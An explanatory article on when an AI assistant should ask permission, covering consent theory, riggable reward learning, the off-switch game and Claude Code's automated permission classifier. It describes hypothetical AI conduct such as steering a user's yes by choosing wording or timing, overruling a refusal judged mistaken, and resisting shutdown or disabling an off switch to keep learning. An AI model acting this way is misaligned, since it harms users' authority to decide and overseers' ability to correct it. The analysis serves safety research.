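# Asking permission when an AI can predict or shape the answer

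## What permission does and the four forms of consent

Consent is the act by which a person makes it permissible for someone else to do what would otherwise wrong them, and permission is what that act gives. Borrowing a mug, operating on a patient or passing on a medical file can wrong a person who has not agreed but be acceptable once they have. "Ask first" is a familiar rule between people and an obvious one to give an AI system that acts on a user's behalf, for example by sending messages or sharing data. The rule relies on the asker usually not knowing the answer in advance and having little control over it. An AI system that can forecast the reply, or choose among many ways of putting the question, may know a good deal about the answer and have considerable control over it. It then becomes unclear what the rule requires, because several things that normally occur together under the name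 of permission can occur separately.

### How a yes changes what others may do

*Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (Jorgensen Bolinger, 2019) starts with the example of a mug. The mug belongs to someone, so other people may not take it. If the owner says a friend may borrow it, the friend wrongs nobody by taking it. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) quotes the legal theorist Heidi Hurd, who wrote that consent turns "a theft into a gift". Taking the mug can also be permissible for other reasons, such as saving a life, but when only the owner's permission matters, the borrower needs consent.

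Philosophers disagree about what consent is. Hurd and others hold that it is a state of mind, and that words and gestures are only evidence of it. On this view, an owner who has silently decided to lend the mug has already made it permissible to take, although a friend who takes it without reason to believe the owner has decided this is still to blame. Others hold that consent is a communicated act, or that it requires both the state of mind and the communication. Jorgensen Bolinger argues that communication must ordinarily be enough, because bystanders also need to know whether anyone has consented. They have some reason to help an owner recover a mug that somebody took without asking, but none once the owner has agreed.

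Her argument includes a thought experiment about a world without consent, in which surgery is permissible whenever the patient stably and autonomously wants it. Arnold asks Beth for an operation that he does not strictly need. Beth has his request, but Arnold may be insincere, or may discover partway through that he did not want the operation. In that case Beth has done him a serious wrong and may owe him compensation. Where consent exists, Arnold can remove this risk for her by agreeing to the operation. An assistant that acts on a forecast of what its user wants, without asking, is in roughly the same position as Beth, and the risk remains unless the forecast is certain.

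Consent also has a scope, the set of acts it covers. Someone who agrees to have her ears pierced permits one person to do one thing. She leaves the choice of needle to the piercer but implicitly rules out a dirty one. Consent to the use of data is harder to limit in this way. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that consent traditionally assumes specific, foreseeable and reversible uses, and that generative AI challenges all three assumptions because it can produce endless new material from data a person once provided.

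### When a yes fails

A yes gives permission only if the person has the capacity to decide, has the relevant information, agrees voluntarily, and has authority over the matter. For example, a person has no authority to lend out a neighbour's mug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats capacity, information and voluntariness as the core of the doctrine in medicine. Under that doctrine, a substantial intervention on a capable adult is impermissible without adequately informed consent, even when it would help her.

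Most of the trouble here comes from the information condition, which Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, divide into what the asker must disclose and what the person agreeing must understand. A surgeon who lies about the risks of an operation fails on disclosure, and Bromwich and Millum argue that deceptive disclosure invalidates consent by controlling the decision. Even when the surgeon is truthful, the patient may understand very little. Disclosing more does not reliably help, since a form that lists every serious risk may be too long for anyone to take in.

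The law has three standards for how much to disclose: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable person would find pertinent, and what the particular person would find pertinent given her own values, reasonable or not. A system that predicts its user well could, in principle, meet the third standard better than most doctors do, but it also couldn't excuse an omission on the grounds that it didn't know what she would find pertinent.

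The philosopher Tom Dougherty describes a case in which Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused had she known. Dougherty holds that Courtney's consent is invalid but that Candace's justifiable ignorance excuses her. Bromwich and Millum find it implausible that an unknown fact of this sort should invalidate consent at all. If Candace had known about Stalin and could predict that Courtney would refuse if told, Dougherty's excuse would no longer apply, and on Bromwich and Millum's view the question would become whether she had a duty to tell Courtney.

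They also endorse a duty to check whether consent is valid. An asker who has reason to think there is a substantial chance that something invalidates it must find out, as a physician must when a patient seems confused after a blow to the head. Forecasting gives an asker more reasons to suspect that consent is invalid.

A no usually binds even if it doesn't meet the conditions that a yes has to meet. For example, a patient may refuse a safe and useful operation because of a simple factual mistake. Even if there is no time to correct the mistake, medical practice forbids forcing the operation on him.

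### Actual, informed, hypothetical and idealized consent

Actual consent is the yes a person gives, whatever they knew or noticed. Informed consent is an actual yes that a person gives freely, understanding what they are agreeing to. Hypothetical consent is the yes a person would give if someone asked, though nobody has. Idealized consent is the yes a person would give if they were better informed, more reflective or less biased.

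Enoch opens his article with three cases that show the difference between hypothetical and idealized consent. In the first, an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion and would have agreed to it if she had been conscious. In the second, a citizen has never accepted the authority of the state but would have done so if he had been rational. In the third, a walker is about to step onto an unstable bridge, and a bystander who shares no language with him holds him back. The walker would have agreed to this if he had known that the bridge was unstable. Enoch calls all three hypothetical consent, but only the patient's is hypothetical in the narrower sense, because waking her would leave her beliefs and values unchanged. The other two are idealized consent, because informing the walker changes what he knows and making the citizen rational could change almost anything about him. Idealized consent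 can conflict with a person's actual refusal, as it does when the walker tries to get past the bystander.

A predicted yes, meaning a system's forecast that a person would agree, is none of the four. It is evidence of hypothetical consent, and it can be wrong. Even a perfect forecast would leave a gap, because consent is a power and powers normally have to be exercised to have their effect. Enoch compares the would-have-agreed defence to telling a thirsty person that under other conditions there would have been water. (He goes on to argue that hypothetical consent sometimes matters anyway, a question that doctors face with unconscious patients.)

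Idealized consent also differs from informed consent, although both involve information. Bromwich and Millum describe a woman who disapproves of adultery, learns that a man is married, sleeps with him anyway and feels very guilty afterwards. Her consent was valid even though she came to regret it. An idealized-consent rule, based on what she would have chosen with more reflection, would treat it as invalid.

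### Ana's health records

In this invented example, Ana has an AI assistant with access to her health records, and an insurer offers a lower premium to people who share theirs. The assistant forecasts a 60% chance that Ana will agree to share hers if it asks a short neutral question. The chance is 35% if it first fully discloses who will read the records, how long the insurer will keep them and what else the insurer may do with them. It is 90% if the assistant waits until she is tired and stresses the saving, and 20% if she has all the information and a week to think.

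| Form of consent | What would satisfy it | Forecast chance | May the assistant send the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Ana says yes to whichever question the assistant puts | 35%, 60% or 90%, depending on the approach | Not before asking. After any yes, it may. |
| Informed | Ana says yes freely, after full disclosure that she has understood | 35% | Not before asking. After a yes to the full version, it may. |
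| Hypothetical | Ana would say yes if the assistant asked | 35%, 60% or 90%, depending on the imagined question | Probably yes by the short question, probably no by the full one. No need to ask. |
| Idealized | Ana would say yes after a week's informed thought | 20% | Probably not, even if she says yes tonight. |

Actual consent seems the firmest of the four because it depends on an observable event, but here it is also the easiest to obtain by choosing how to ask. Hypothetical consent has no definite answer until someone specifies the imagined question, and even then a 60% forecast permits sending only if "more likely than not" is a high enough standard. Asking late in the evening may also count as manipulation, depending on how one defines it, and a manipulated yes would fail the voluntariness condition.

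If the forecasts are all about the same woman, the chance that she would say yes when tired and no after a week's thought is at least 90% − 20% = 70%. So if she does say yes in the evening, the chance that she would have said no after reflection is at least 70/90, or about 78%. The short neutral question has a 60% chance of getting a yes, and full disclosure would have reversed at least 25 of those 60 points, or about 42% of the yeses. An ordinary clerk asking the short question would not know this. The assistant does, and a 42% chance that the missing facts would change her answer seems enough to trigger something like the duty to check.

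Researchers test such forecasts by building "digital twins" of real people. They give a language model a person's earlier answers, then test it on answers it has not seen. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites interview-based twins that scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a US opinion survey. A score of 1.0 would mean that the twin matched a person's answers as well as the person did when asked again two weeks later. But demographic facts alone gave 0.74, and the score for economic games was only 0.66. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins that had an average accuracy of 71.7% and reproduced about half of the behavioural effects in their benchmark. The share of effects reproduced is probably more relevant here, because the Ana example requires forecasting how an answer shifts with circumstances.

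Some of this accuracy may also reflect what people have in common rather than knowledge of the individual. In personality questionnaires, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many model configurations stayed close to population averages even when their average error was low. The most convincing exception was GPT-4, by then an old model. Exact percentages for one person are therefore optimistic, but an assistant could steer someone's answer without them. Knowing that people in general agree more readily when they are tired and thinking about money would be enough to raise the chance of a yes.

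### Splintering

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this general problem with concepts "model splintering". In his view, most concepts are labels for features that usually occur together. When the world changes, or someone's model of it does, those features can separate, and the label no longer determines which of them counts.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example of a concept whose old definition stopped working. Before the twentieth century, a stopped heart came with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain, so it worked well as a definition of death. Then surgeons learned to stop hearts and restart them. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Armstrong calls the solution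 concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to a new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

Sometimes only one extension is plausible. A car in a new colour is still a car. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, Armstrong says temperature has two plausible extensions, the physicist's quantity and the felt sense of hot and cold. He also describes an AI whose reward depends on images of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". While the faces and words match perfectly, the data fit both a reward for smiles and a reward for the word "happy". Once the AI can write on the images, it can put "happy" on an unsmiling face, which would satisfy only the second reward.

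The formal version concerns reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour. Start with a simple model M, which describes situations by a few features, and a reward function R defined on those features. A richer model M* adds features. For the familiar situations, a map q takes each detailed description e in M* back to its simple description q(e) in M. A reward function R* on the richer model extends R if

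R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every familiar situation e.

R* can take any value outside the familiar situations. R splinters when several natural extensions differ on situations that have some chance of occurring, or when no natural extension exists. "Natural" means roughly that the extension is simple to state and fits the old cases closely, though Armstrong leaves both criteria vague. Without some such restriction, every reward would splinter all the time, because one can always invent an extension that reverses itself on an arbitrary date.

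The reward R represents the rule "act only after a yes". It gives +1 for acting after a yes, −1 for acting without one and 0 for doing nothing. The simple model records only whether the asker asked, what the reply was and whether the asker then acted. The richer model adds the wording, the facts disclosed, the time of day, and the replies that other wordings or a week's thought would have produced. Each of the four forms of consent gives one way to extend R to the richer model.

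The four forms of consent usually coincide in familiar cases. A neighbour who wants to borrow a ladder has more or less one way of asking, and his request contains nearly everything the owner needs to know. If she says yes, her consent is both actual and informed. It is also the answer she would have given had he only wondered, and she would probably stand by it next week. Because the neighbour cannot foresee her reply, he cannot rely on a forecast instead of asking, or choose the wording most likely to get a yes. Human askers do face exceptions, such as the unconscious patient, but people can mostly treat them as special cases. Ana's assistant has several possible wordings and a forecast for each, so the four forms normally diverge.

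### When the asker can choose the answer

Choosing the question can amount to choosing the answer. In a small model from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), a child will take up whichever career a parent names. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1. The child may ask either parent, and the first answer is final.

Suppose the child knows that the parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one. Asking is then real learning, because the answer depends on a fact that the child cannot affect. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then decides the career by choosing whom to ask, which makes the process riggable, meaning that the asker's policy shifts the expected answer. Ana's assistant has a weaker version of this power.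 It can raise the chance of a yes from 35% to 90% by switching from the full disclosure to the late-evening question.

Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a grid with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south, representing two careers, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. When the parents were known to disagree, the agent walked to the mother to get an answer on record, though it could already predict that answer, and then walked back for the money. It scored 9.5, but would have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. When both parents were known to favour medicine, the agent asked neither because it could predict the reply. Until it asked, its learning rule treated the careers as equally likely, so it took the money for a nominal score of 4.9. Judged by the career both parents would have named, its score was −0.1.

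Their fix is to tie the reward to an answer that the agent cannot affect. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now has an incentive to write the note itself. This incentive disappears if the agent is told to maximise what the person would have written had nobody switched it on, because forging a note gives it no information about what that would have been. On the grid, they fixed the reward as whatever the mother would say, and the agent stopped making pointless trips.

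For Ana, the equivalent might be the answer she would give to a standard disclosure text at ten in the morning. The assistant would then gain nothing by picking the hour or the phrasing. But a hypothetical yes would replace her actual one, unless the rule also required the assistant to show her the text and wait for her answer. Somebody would still have to choose the text, and in this example that choice makes the difference between 60% and 35%.

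### Asking for guidance and acting conservatively

When an AI detects splintering, Armstrong suggests that it either ask people which extension they meant or act conservatively, being more cautious the more the extensions disagree.

Conservatism works fairly well for Ana. The assistant could require both an actual yes after full disclosure and a forecast that she would stand by it after a week. The chance of meeting both conditions cannot exceed 20%, so the assistant most likely won't send the records. Ana may miss a saving she would have welcomed, but she can still send the records later, whereas sending them now could not be undone. The unconscious patient has no comparable safe default, because withholding blood is also a decision.

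In the AXRP interview, Armstrong proposes a gentler way of combining extensions, such as adding the logarithms of their scores, so that an outcome does badly overall if any one extension scores it close to zero. He calls this a placeholder, not a full method, and accepts that it does not really work when the extensions are directly opposed. Some of the disagreement over consent is of this kind, because hypothetical consent can permit sending the records without telling Ana, which informed consent forbids.

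Asking for guidance has a more awkward problem, because it relies on asking, which is the concept in doubt. The assistant would ask Ana or its developers what sort of yes the rule requires. It could word that question in different ways too, and forecast the reply to each. An assistant that could get a 90% chance of a yes by choosing when to ask about the records might do the same when asking about the rule.

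People could settle the meaning before the system can influence their answer. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of rigorous work, and that a learning process people can still modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. They add that if the process is "asking a parent", someone has to define both "asking" and "parent", which may mean solving the symbol grounding problem of how to tie a system's internal symbols to the things they stand for. Two years later, in the interview, Armstrong said he strongly believed concept extrapolation could solve part of that problem but that he had not proven it.

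## A robot that asks because it is unsure

An AI system might ask permission even if no rule requires it, because the answer helps it do what its user wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a game between a human and a robot to study when a robot would let people switch it off, but the game also works as a model of asking permission. The robot can act, do nothing, or propose the act and wait for an answer.

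### The game and its theorem

The robot is considering a single act that has utility U for the human, where utility measures how good an outcome is by her own preferences. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. If the robot acts, the result is U. If it does nothing, the result is 0. If it proposes the act, the result is U when she approves and 0 when she refuses. In this game, refusing is the same as switching the robot off.

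The theorem assumes a rational human, who approves if U is at least 0 and refuses otherwise. With such a human, asking is never worse for the robot than acting or doing nothing. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

If the robot asks, the person allows the action when its utility U is positive and blocks it when U is negative, so asking is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without asking, the robot has to make one choice for all cases, and the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0), which is never larger.

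The result depends on several assumptions:

- The robot maximises expected utility, and the only utility it cares about is the human's.
- The human knows U and answers accordingly.
- Asking is free, and the act is worth the same whether or not the robot asked first.
- The game lasts one round, and her answer is the only new information the robot can get.

The answer is useful only because it is correlated with U. If the human approved at random with probability p, asking would be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting without asking and doing nothing.

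Researchers call such games assistance games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists principles behind them, including that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about those preferences.

### Booking Alice's hotel

Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, illustrates it with a hotel booking, an example that Neth (2025) works through in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, Alice's AI assistant, is deciding whether to book her an expensive hotel. Rob thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

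Now suppose Rob is more confident and puts the range at −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking is still slightly better.

The general case is a uniform range from −a to b, with b at least as large as a:

value of booking = (b − a)/2 = (b² − a²)/(2(a + b))

value of asking = b/(a + b) × b/2 = b²/(2(a + b))

gain from asking = a²/(2(a + b))

The chance that Alice refuses is r = a/(a + b). If w = a + b is the width of the range, the gain is r²w/2, so halving the chance of refusal while w stays fixed cuts the gain to a quarter.

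| Range of utilities | Chance of refusal | Book outright | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −20 to 80 | 20% | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −5 to 95 | 5% | 45 | 45.125 | 0.125 |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 |

Asking has some benefit whenever Alice might refuse, so Rob would always ask if doing so never inconvenienced her. But it usually does, since she has to stop what she is doing and think about hotels. If an interruption makes Alice worse off by 0.5 and the range is 100 wide, Rob asks only when a²/200 is more than 0.5, which means a must be more than 10. At exactly 10, Rob is indifferent. Below that, it books without asking, even though there may be nearly a one in ten chance that Alice would have refused.

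The threshold depends on the stakes. Rob asks when r, the chance of refusal, is greater than √(2c/w), where c is the penalty for interrupting and w is the width of the range. If the range were 10,000 wide and the penalty were still 0.5, Rob would ask whenever the chance of refusal was above 1%. This seems roughly how a good human assistant behaves, checking before signing a lease but not before buying milk. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) makes a similar point with a household robot that asks before it picks up each mug or touches a cushion. Such a robot would be safe but practically useless, so an optimal robot will sometimes act without asking.

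They also show that a refusal becomes ambiguous once the game has more than one round. Suppose Alice tells the robot to switch off after its first proposal, with 99 rounds left. The robot infers that the proposed act was bad, stays on and proposes a different one. Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third reply, "wait", which refuses the act without switching the robot off, so the robot can stay on without disobeying her.

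Some software already forecasts its users' permission decisions. When Alice is likely to agree, a better forecast makes r smaller, so in this model Rob has less reason to ask. Designers could try to keep Rob asking by making it less sure than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Adding uncertainty beyond that point lowers the value, and lowers it more sharply when the robot has more acts to choose from.

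### When the answer may be wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

They model a less extreme version of this with a human who approves with probability

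1/(1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how erratic she is. She makes most of her mistakes on close calls and few on important ones. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking is

σ² × (average rise in her chance of approving per unit of U) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess).

Asking is therefore worthwhile when the robot is uncertain of U and her answers depend on how good the act is. If the robot is certain of U, any chance that she answers wrongly makes asking worse than acting on its own judgement.

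Neth uses a simpler kind of error. With probability ε, Alice's answer is the opposite of what she really prefers, regardless of how much is at stake. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. On the range from −10 to 90, asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This is less than the 40 from booking outright once ε is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. For a range from −a to b, the threshold is a²/(a² + b²). Rob would stop asking if Alice were wrong more than 31% of the time on the original range, or more than 0.01% of the time on the range from −1 to 99.

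The 1.2% figure is somewhat harsh because it is calculated with mistakes equally common on important and trivial bookings. If Alice instead erred mainly on close calls, as in the formula with β, she could be wrong in about 8% of cases over the same range before booking without asking became better. That raises the threshold, but for any error rate above zero in Neth's model, Rob still stops asking once he is confident enough.

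Rob could also ask and then ignore the answer. Suppose ε is 2% and Alice says no. Rob now thinks there is about a 16% chance that she really wants the hotel. Booking it would gain her 45 on average if she does and lose her 5 if she doesn't, so booking against her refusal has an expected value of about 2.8. If Rob is free to choose after hearing her, it will book regardless of her answer. Neth uses this to distinguish deferring from learning, because a robot that defers gives up the option of overruling the answer. Rob's calculation leaves out the rule that even a mistaken no is usually binding.

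Overruling Alice may be sensible if Rob's starting beliefs about her are good, but Neth worries that they may not be. The game was meant to spare designers from writing down human preferences correctly. Once answers can mislead, designers have to get the robot's prior probabilities right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth applies this to Russell's example of a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. A sufficiently confident robot would carry out the plan without asking anyone.

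His other objection is that a robot may not value the answer in the first place. The theorem resembles a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good, who showed that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision:

Σ p(E) × max_f E[f | E] ≥ max_f E[f],

where E ranges over the things one might learn and f over the available acts. Good's proof needs an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can prefer not to know, because evidence is sometimes misleading. Correct updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic robot shouldn't be certain it will manage it.

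This objection seems weaker when Rob asks permission. If Alice always answers correctly and Rob must do as she says, asking gives the better of U and 0, whatever U is. Even a very cautious robot has no reason to avoid asking, and it doesn't need to update its beliefs. The objection applies mainly when Rob hears the answer, revises its beliefs and then decides for itself, which is closer to consulting Alice than to asking her permission.

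### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

So far Alice has known everything relevant to her answer. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, an assistant has written code to delete some of a user's files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the code is compatible with only one of them. She knows which version she has, the assistant knows which version the code fits, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs:

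| | Code fits 1.0 | Code fits 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?" and says nothing about compatibility. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 to her on average. A user with version 2.0 should approve, because running it is worth +2 to her on average. Always asking is worth 1 overall. The best policy is worth 7/4, and it runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0. Asking about the 1.0 code never prevents the bad outcome, because a user with version 2.0 approves it anyway, and it loses the +3 whenever the user has version 1.0, because she refuses.

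The user here is rational and the assistant shares her interests exactly, yet it does better by sometimes not asking, because the question leaves out what she needs to know. If the assistant told her which version the code fits, she would approve only the two good combinations, and always asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always ask without losing anything. This result supports informed consent on purely practical grounds.

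Smaller improvements in what people know are less reliable. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant's best policy is to ask every time if the user can see only the first digit of her version number. If she can see the whole number, the best policy is to ask about only one of the two kinds of code. She can then infer which kind it is from being asked, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who doesn't infer anything from being asked. Giving her more information can make the result worse, so an assistant could have an incentive to keep her less informed.

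They also prove that an assistant never needs to ask the user if it already knows everything relevant that she knows.

### Fully updated deference

If a robot defers only because it is uncertain about what people want, it stops deferring once it has learned all it can. An assistant that keeps learning about its user might eventually reach that point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The robot may stop deferring even earlier, because a robot that expects to work out later what people want has a reason to avoid being switched off before it can finish learning and act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their conclusion, where a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

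*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using a robot that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. The robot concludes that people don't want blue paperclips. If it had to choose immediately between guessing again and letting the programmer take over, the second would probably be better, because she knows what she wants. But it can also resist, find out which remaining theory fits best and act on that. If all three theories are wrong, the robot may fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour.

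Russell replied that the theorem also covers resisting. Continuing to observe is itself an act, he said, so unless the robot is certain that observing is harmless, it should propose it and wait. He also argued that a robot could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave the right one zero probability. If the prior excluded the exact goal but included one only 0.1% worse, he added, people would probably still do far better than on their own.

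Yudkowsky answered that the robot doesn't need to be certain. It stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, and it can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle on something far from human values. According to the 2022 article, the central question is whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

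Hadfield-Menell discussed the same problem on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that if the inference is set up properly and the uncertainty is truly gone, "you do actually not need an off switch". He added that people's preferences may drift, which would give the robot something new to learn. (A robot that changes those preferences itself is a separate problem.)

He also described a simulation in which a person told a robot each round which of ten actions she wanted, and the robot could obey or choose for itself. A robot that used its own judgement did better than an obedient one as long as its model included the features she cared about, even if the model also had irrelevant ones. When enough features were missing, it could disobey her in the first round, and it generally never recovered. Watching her more closely may not help, because her behaviour alone can't always show whether she has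 made a mistake or cares about something the model leaves out.

The simulation was simple and artificial, but it gives some support to Yudkowsky's side. Russell seems right that a good enough prior would avoid the problem. But as in Neth's argument, the difficulty is then getting the prior right, and the robot's willingness to ask can't be relied on to correct a bad one.

### A yes as evidence and a yes as authority

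Within the game, a robot certain of the answer gains nothing by asking. Russell and Yudkowsky don't dispute this, though they disagree about whether the robot's final model would be right. Russell describes a robot that is certain as indifferent between asking and acting, so even a tiny penalty for interrupting would stop it from asking.

This is because Alice's answer in the game is only evidence about her welfare. Her approval doesn't change the booking's value, U, or give Rob any new right. A forecast is also evidence about her welfare, so a good enough forecast makes her answer redundant.

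If consent is an exercise of a right to decide, a forecast of someone's answer doesn't replace the answer. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes two hospital patients who need a feeding tube and refuse it. Bob is competent to decide, and Carl isn't. The person deciding for Carl may still choose not to insert the tube because he so clearly doesn't want it, for example if forcing it on him would cause more distress than the tube is worth. Carl's refusal can outweigh everything else, but only as part of a judgement about what is good for him. Bob's refusal is an order that only he has the authority to give, and it excludes the doctor's view of his good from the decision, however strong her reasons. Groll calls Carl's will substantially decisive and Bob's structurally decisive.

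He contrasts this with authority about facts. We can coherently say that someone's demand is a reason to comply even though complying will do no good, but not that an expert's making a false claim is a reason to believe it.

Rob treats Alice more like Carl than like Bob. A defender of assistance games could reply that people often care about being asked, so Alice's utility should include it. If being asked is worth k to her, Rob asks whenever a²/(2(a + b)) + k is greater than the interruption cost. If k is large enough, Rob asks even when it is certain of the answer. Adding k probably captures much of what people dislike about an assistant that acts on its own. But Rob can still trade k against other things. If Rob thought a refusal was probably a mistake and enough was at stake, it would overrule Alice, which a doctor is not allowed to do to Bob.

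If Alice is paying for the hotel, the authority view implies that booking it without her agreement wrongs her even if she would have said yes. Groll argues that you can disrespect a person's will even while doing what they want because they want it. A robot that books because it predicts Alice would approve seems to do this. Enoch separates two concerns about autonomy, sovereignty (roughly, having the final say) and nonalienation (roughly, living in line with one's deep commitments). Acting on an accurate forecast could protect Alice's nonalienation, but it would leave her without the final say.

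The authority view doesn't require a robot to ask about every mug. Alice can give Rob standing permission to book any hotel below a certain price, and Rob then has to ask only about bookings that permission doesn't cover. This could save her about as many interruptions as forecasting her answers would, but she would set the limit herself.

Someone who cares only about welfare might also want robots to treat people's answers as binding. If designers can't trust a robot's prior, a firm rule against overruling people may produce better results than letting the robot judge each case. Groll leaves open whether the practice of letting people decide is ultimately justified by the good it does.

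Some recent models do not derive deference from uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) makes deference a separate value that ranks above the robot's task, and proves that the robot then defers in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also does not rely on uncertainty about preferences, and studies when to apply limited human oversight. A robot that ranks deference above its task could have a reason to ask even when it is sure of the answer.

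## Software that answers permission prompts for the user

In the hotel model, an assistant with a good enough forecast stops asking because the answer is rarely worth the interruption. Some software companies have also cut back on asking users, but for a different reason. Their programs asked so often that users stopped paying attention, so the companies built software to answer for them. The best-documented case is Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A developer gives it a task in ordinary language, and it edits files and runs commands on her computer. In its original default mode, it asked for approval before nearly every edit or command.

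### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes this largely to approval fatigue, in which people who must approve dozens or hundreds of prompts a day stop reading them.

A high approval rate doesn't show this by itself. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a careful reader would approve about 97% of them too, and the rise from 93% could mean that users got more tired or that the agent got better. Users' responses to plans are stronger evidence. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task before starting, users reject it 39% of the time, 13 times the rate for single commands. Part of this gap presumably exists because rejecting a plan often just means "do it another way". But the gap still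 suggests that people think harder about one question covering the whole task than about a hundred covering its parts.

Many users had also found ways to avoid permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) in advance. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% with a rule such as "allow any Python program". The second kind of rule is almost as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can. At some point, 62% of users had turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

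Each of these rules records permission the user really gave, but its scope is very broad. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" on a harmless script probably has similar scripts in mind, but the software may record a yes to far more. In auto mode, software reviews commands in the user's place. This mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on, even though users did give that permission, because those rules would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

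### The study of 1,053 testers

To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one ordinary prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

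The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier, which is the model that reviews commands in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Human review would have added very little to the classifier. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937.

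The testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of this drop may be a selection effect, because testers who approve everything without reading it get through more prompts. But even early in a session, before they had much time to tire, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

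A test environment is a good place to measure attention because the experimenters planted the dangerous command and know the right answer. In real work, nobody knows how many bad commands went through unnoticed. It is a much weaker measure of consent. The testers weren't working in their own codebases, so a destructive command threatened nothing of theirs, and they may have approved it out of carelessness or reasonable indifference. A developer working on her own project might block more commands, because she has more to lose and knows which folder holds the only copy of something. She might also block fewer, if she has used the tool for months without an accident. The study can't show which is more likely. Its commands were also clearly dangerous, while many hard cases in real work involve commands that are harmful only if the user didn't intend them.

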